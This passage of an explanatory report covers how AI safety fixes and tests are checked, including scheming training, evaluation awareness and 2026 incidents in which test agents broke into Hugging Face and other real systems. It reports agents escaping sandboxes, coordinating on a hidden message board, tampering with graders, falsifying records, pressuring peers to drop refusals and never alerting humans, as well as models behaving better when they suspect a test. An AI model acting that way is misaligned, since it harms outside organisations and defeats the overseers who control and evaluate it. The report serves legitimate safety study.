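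The same researchers found a flaw in one of the original comparisons. GPT-4.1, a newer model, had seemed unharmed by insecure code written for legitimate purposes, but it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when the questions used similar classroom wording.

These results matter outside the laboratory because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues say it may work better for Claude than in their own experiments because Claude learns from answers it wrote itself, which include its reasoning. When they added each of these conditions separately, the hidden misbehaviour became rarer but did not disappear. For example, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced the rate from 21.6% to 11.6% when the original instruction was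 present. They did not test the full reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses, so it remains unclear whether the hidden misbehaviour occurs in real products.

MacDiarmid's team had encountered a similar problem. They took a model that had learned to cheat and gave it the usual safety training, which consists of conversations. It then stopped misbehaving in conversation-style tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who had only chatted with the model would have thought the training had worked.

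Researchers are still looking for a better remedy. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This reduced misaligned answers on subjects outside the bad data from 41% to 17%, which is about as good as ordinary inoculation prompting but well short of eliminating them.

Researchers broke all of these models on purpose, usually by training them on far more bad data than a careful developer would let through, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how common the fault is in commercial models. But they show that a developer's fix can stop the fault from appearing in the usual tests while leaving it in the model, and that finding it then may require knowing what was wrong with the training data.

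### Checking a repair for scheming

A repair is even harder to check when the fault is concealment, as in scheming, where a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. If scheming disappears from tests after training, the model may have stopped or may be hiding it better, and the two look the same from outside. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tried to tell the two apart in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

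As a stand-in for scheming, researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then retrained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read and reason about written principles before it acts. Under these principles, the model must not take covert actions or strategically deceive, must report violations, and must refuse and alert a person if it cannot comply. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would behave well in unfamiliar situations, where one that had only learned which acts get punished might not.

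Other researchers independently built the tests, using different methods and scenarios from those in the training. The tests included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained.

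The improvement was much smaller on a separate OpenAI test built to represent ChatGPT traffic, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In a typical case, the model claimed to have fixed a user's code when it had not. OpenAI warns against comparing the two reductions directly, because the tests measure different things in different ways. Even so, a developer should not expect a thirtyfold improvement in a laboratory test to carry over to the product.

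Part of the thirtyfold drop in covert actions may also have occurred because the retrained models recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add that recognition, and more common when they removed it.

The study was mainly useful for checking whether a repair had worked, which it did unusually well by using new, independently built tests and an experiment on the most likely source of error. The results were mixed, and researchers could not have obtained them from customers' conversations, because models in ordinary use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that would do significant harm. OpenAI described the training as an early method. The company had separately trained GPT-5 to admit when a task was impossible, but GPT-5 still often cheated on the harder tasks in ImpossibleBench.

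### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

The most informative case began by accident, when several Claude models got online during hacking exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. The models had written that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements to reflect what the models believed. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

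A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic kept the operational explanation but added two faults in the models. Its full assessment in September named them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims in July about what the models believed based on what they had written.

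The new diagnosis relied heavily on resampling, in which a researcher picks a point in an incident's transcript, edits what the model has seen, and lets the model continue from there many times. If an edit changes how often the model attacks, the edited detail was probably influencing it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems.

Resampling has weaknesses. The model continues a transcript that may already be full of misconduct, which can encourage more. Other models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than any single rate.

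#### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public registry, had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated. If that belief had been driving its behaviour, evidence against it should have changed what the model did. The researchers added signs that the registry was real just before the model committed to its plan. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. Only telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

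Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When separate copies of the model saw the same material one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, about 1% of the model's steps showed that it had clearly recognised signs that it was dealing with real systems.

Mythos 5 seems to have kept going because of its own previous actions. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

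#### The internal research model

Resampling showed that this model's encouraging result in July may have been luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company and backed off, it did so again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

It was more responsive than Mythos 5 in other ways. When the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time. Its assigned target had gone offline during the exercise, which made the task impossible. When the researchers edited the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four steps of discovering the problem in every rerun.

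#### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company it was attacking as real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of reruns without the extra evidence and 67% with it. It had treated its access as authorized without checking. A notice that access was prohibited reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

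The incidents looked alike, but the models went wrong in different ways. A clear statement of permission would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a way to abandon the task might have stopped the research model. Mythos 5 is more worrying, because weaker versions of the truth did not stop it. These differences were not clear from the transcripts alone in July, and attempts to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity gave only weak hints. The experiments were therefore most valuable for explaining the failures, which had been discovered through an accident during testing that the company's usual pre-release checks failed to predict.

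### Recreating the incidents

Resampling starts partway through a bad situation that the model being tested did not create. To see what models would do from the beginning, Anthropic built new exercises on a simulated internet, run by an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour. One exercise was a misconfigured hacking task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system. They also gave the models programming tasks unrelated to hacking that could not be finished without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

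| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did far better than Mythos 5. Sandbox results improved broadly over time. In the hacking tests, however, the two newest models caused severe harm somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so their improvement over Mythos 5 was mostly a return to near the earlier level after an unusually bad model. Anthropic doubts that the exercise can rank models precisely, because the results depend on how the auditor behaves.

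The recreation is also limited as a check on repairs because, in every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. A real attack and a harmless one in a simulation can look the same on such a test. Anthropic also says the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor actively searches for bad behavior.

The table does help with a dispute over blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* read the assessment as evidence of a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one contractor had built every exercise involved. Properly sealed exercises would have prevented the incidents, as the company agrees. But in the recreation, rates of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% across models given the same kind of broken exercise, so the choice of model also mattered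 a great deal.

### What Anthropic could not explain

The company also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in training and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. In one common form, a model reasoned that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the automatic tests would not check for it. If training were rewarding the habit, one would expect the rates to rise as training went on, but they did not.

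A more specific pattern looked promising. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated, which was true in training. Models that spend much of their training in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The pattern was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models, though it became rarer during training.

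Reward hacking is another suspected cause of Anthropic's own incidents. The company deliberately trained a model organism on 80 flawed training environments that had allowed models to cheat. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs of a simplified recreation of the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to serious misconduct, but it does not show that cheating caused Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic claims only that the two were probably related to some extent.

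The clearest finding concerns training tasks that the company left out of the released Mythos 5. These tasks had a legitimate obstacle, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The company had trained one version with the tasks and one without. It released the one without them because staff found it more usable and suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. The company now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

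This kind of training can reduce biased reasoning, and Anthropic has since expanded it. The company has also removed or fixed many flawed environments and added the recreated incidents to its pre-release checks. It has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, which is important because nearly all the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's study of its own models.

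In the company's own figures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 4.7 on the same scale, slightly worse than Mythos 5, yet they did severe harm less than half as often in the recreated hacking exercise. Biased reasoning, at least as the company scores it, therefore cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse.

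## How far can a test result be trusted?

A test can miss a failure that users later run into. This happens when testers run too few tests, overlook what happened in them, or test a model that behaves better because it detects signs of a test. A test can also produce a failure that would never occur outside it, because the scenario or the instructions push the model towards that result.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

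The formula for repeated attacks also tells a tester how many runs to make. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, then

P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure needs (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that every run passes, to equal 0.05, which means

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n runs, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day.

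AISI found that agents had acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs in its July 2026 hacking exercise. At that rate, 36 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic's first review of its own hacking tests, as quoted by Willison, found that a model had got into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for the same 95% chance, and 1,000 runs would give a 4% chance.

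| Tests | Runs with a failure | Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 36 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 13 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 104 |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | about 70,000 |

AISI's overall rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but only AISI intended its agents to have internet access. Neither rate measures how a model behaves in general.

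The figure of 36 runs also comes from pooling seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with failures and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other. A tester would need only 13 runs to catch Mythos 5, but 36 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would show no failure about a third of the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is rough, because one failure in 35 runs is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 15%.

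The other five models averaged about nine runs each. For so few runs, 3/n is too crude, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, which is above the 21% observed for Mythos 5. A clean record in this exercise is therefore weak evidence that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

The formula assumes that runs do not affect one another, but in AISI's exercise some did. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt. Anthropic's failures were also clustered, since four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

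A clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks when many of the runs repeat the same exercise. Suppose a tester runs ten exercises ten times each and sees no failures, but whether the model fails depends entirely on the exercise. The 100 runs then count as only ten independent trials. At 95% confidence, as many as 26% of all such exercises could provoke the failure, compared with 3% if all 100 trials had been independent.

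Testers also have to notice a failure when it happens. If each of n runs has a probability p of failure and reviewers catch a fraction d of failures, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ, so a review that misses half of them needs about twice as many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first count was too low because the AI agent that carried out the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. AISI treats its own counts of cheating during tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

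### Clean results for the wrong reasons

After the July incident, AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

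Opus 5.5's attack rate of zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. A model that stops because it cannot find a way to attack might go ahead if the attack were easier, and a more skilled successor might find a way. The researchers think this may partly explain why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

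The researchers also found that asking a model about an attack is a poor substitute for watching what it does. They took the transcript of Mythos 5's most serious run in July and stopped it just before the attack, where a summary of the agent's earlier work replaced its full history, as often happens in long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the target.

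With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Still, Mythos 5 could have passed a test that only asked it about such attacks, even though it carried them out in practice.

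### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

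A clean test result can lose most of its value if the model suspects a test in 96% of runs. Suppose a developer runs an alignment test 1,000 times and sees no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Even this estimate assumes that the model writes down every suspicion. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes Mythos acting as if it were in a test, with no sign of this in its chain of thought.

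The calculation may also be too harsh. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it might behave the same either way. The suspicion matters only as far as it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. When OpenAI and Apollo Research edited test awareness into models' reasoning, the models took covert actions less often. Researchers have also suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger akulakov reports in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that the model then cooperated with misuse and deceived people slightly more often.

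This makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's newer models have improved. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether better alignment or greater awareness explains the drop in attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

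Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity as well as its words. Each transcript in its automated audits gets a score from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. AISI's 96% came from different tests and a less strict measure. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company publishes these percentages without estimating how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, since readers need that estimate to know how far to discount a good result.

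Outside testers have already had to qualify their findings. Ivanov notes in a forum post that Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. To test whether models will sabotage safety research, AISI has them act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, a method described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In a later round of these tests, AISI found no unprompted sabotage but warned about rising evaluation awareness. When given a sabotage attempt to continue, Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

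Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. With that access, they could look for signs that the model suspects it is being tested but hasn't said so, and suppress that suspicion during the test. This would be more direct than making the test more realistic, but suppressing one kind of internal activity may also change others.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may do things it would not do to real ones. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore difficult to apply to real systems, and AISI left the model out of its experiments on the July transcript. But a model can also wrongly believe that its targets are fake. During the actual July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated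 and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Contrived scenarios and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), makes the best-known case that tests exaggerate. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers wrote down such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance.

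The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and OpenAI has not released the full transcript. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which might have been just bad moves. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show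 only that models follow instructions.

Critics of contrived scenarios question what such tests can prove. In one Anthropic test, a model discovered an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. The scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a less artificial situation. The critics propose a control that keeps the conflict but makes the story harmless. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better. If it also wavers between the desserts, then wavering over a shutdown order may be a response to conflicting instructions and have little to do with self-preservation.

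Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "knows" and "pretends". In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues liken this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor photos from outdoor ones. Newer evidence is harder to dismiss this way, because models now raise the possibility that they are being tested during the test itself, and editing that thought changes what they do.

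The critics anticipate the reply that a single example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repetition will show which. The reply still has some force, because one failure is enough to disprove a claim that a system never fails.

Another reply is that AI, unlike chimpanzees, keeps improving, so slow and careful studies may arrive too late. The critics accept this but think researchers put too much weight on speed. They reject the argument that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, saying that weak studies damage the whole field's credibility.

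Part of the critique doesn't apply to the July incident, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone and the people they targeted were real. AISI's follow-up also included much of what its own critics had asked for, such as counts, several models, 100 varied scenarios and controlled changes to what the models saw. The follow-up was still somewhat artificial. Each simulated challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which may have pushed the models towards extreme measures, although long tasks often produce such summaries. The behaviour is also not good evidence of scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards finishing its task, and they call their evidence for the cause indirect.

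### Instructions that steer the search

Testers can influence their results before a test begins. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways. Some only told people to make the AI behave badly, while others gave a detailed list of harms. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm may therefore have very little in common.

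The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, AISI and two other organisations, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the vaguest versions named only that category, the middle ones named loss of life, and the most specific added a particular way of causing it. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each version, refined them and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

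Attacks succeeded more often with the vaguest and the most specific instructions than with those in between, and more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. These patterns held when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

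The finding about detail is the firmest because the researchers varied detail directly. Differences in length, examples and definitions came mostly from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways that could explain some of the apparent effects. The attackers were models using a single method of attack, and human testers may respond differently. But the experiment shows that attack success rates can differ between two reports because of how the instructions were worded, even when the model is the same. A tester comparing two models should give both sets of attackers the same text.

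### Repeating a test, and testing for show

Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a red-teaming result without the instructions that produced it. Some teams release their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others never describe them. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers state their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, and that people who disagree design experiments together.

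When full publication would be dangerous, a second team can examine the same evidence in private. Anthropic and AISI agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw censored versions. Both organisations found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing. They discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent replications would be. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

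A repeatable test can still be for show. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation records what the testers find, decides which problems matter most, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. They expect a company to know which risks it is accepting, even if it does not fix everything. They also point to the lack of agreement on what AI red-teaming should cover and how to judge it, which makes it easy for a company to say it has done some.

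The instruction study adds to this worry. Because instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover, a company could, perhaps unintentionally, run a large and expensive exercise that was unlikely to find anything awkward. A low success rate would then look like good news about the model. This criticism does not apply to every test, however. OpenAI and Apollo Research used theirs to check a repair and published the failures that remained. AISI changed its monitoring and internet access after July, but only after an accident prompted it to.

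## What happened when AI agents under test attacked real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their hacking tests had attacked people or organisations outside the tests. OpenAI announced its case on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases, and on 28 July AISI's alarm went off. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests, although METR and Redwood Research independently investigated part of OpenAI's case.

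### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test the limits of its models' abilities. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given software weakness to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrict its public products. It also let some agents work on a problem for far longer than customers can. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone.

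In a separate technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to get online anyway and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on a shared internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly with the help of what they had read on the board.

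People at OpenAI saw signs of this three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service until it broke down. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about. This also happened to erase the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

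According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the breakdown did not know about the message board or see how much it mattered. But staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing why the warning had not reached those leaders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July and built a new message board that day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the board up to 13 July. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6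 Sol.

Most of these agents were stuck. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. That is more than the 22% left unsolved, so OpenAI's models had probably passed some tasks that have no legitimate solution, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board.

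Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym that produced the flag for any task. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to get round this check, though OpenAI's version didn't include it and they could have passed by submitting the flag.

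They organised this work among themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it directly or through others. Some groups tried to alter the software they were supposed to attack, while others tried to tamper with the grading or falsify the records of their own actions. Some experiments required an agent to give up its chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

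The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them on the board. The next morning, agents began extracting data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

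METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn something about the grader, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main one seemed to be learning about the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that already has an answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

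### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, and another wrote "We should not." OpenAI also found agents that disrupted the transfer of private data to stop it.

Other agents ruled out some tactics but kept attacking. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed it, saying that writing to a real person under these circumstances would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed it had also found the Hugging Face credentials, and it later worked out how to extract data from the company's servers.

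Pressure from other agents could also lead an agent to drop its refusal. One agent recognised that its task covered only the assigned target and paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

Refusals were rare overall. METR found that agents often recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this seldom changed what they did. No agent alerted a human. A search of all transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and they decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to reach anyone.

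These findings come from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine them, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them, so the numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. At least 96 transcripts also contained results the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

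### The harm to Hugging Face and others

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also took credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging system, and copied some private data into public datasets. They altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Outside Hugging Face, the agents used someone's account at an unnamed storage service to hold stolen material and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI says its own customers' data was untouched.

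Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI detected a problem in its own network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model and had picked up tools earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

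OpenAI's alarm therefore came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after an internal team had seen the first message board. By then the attack had died down. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack and so was not responding to it.

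OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its other work, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be somewhat optimistic because OpenAI now knows what such an attack looks like. Staff had correctly identified the message board in June without monitoring software and decided to let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it.

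Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing to help build defences. He called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its full technical report a month later.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody at Anthropic knew about. Irregular, the contractor, had built the capture-the-flag exercises, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines online. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It had turned off the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, but the models still had their ordinary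 safety training.

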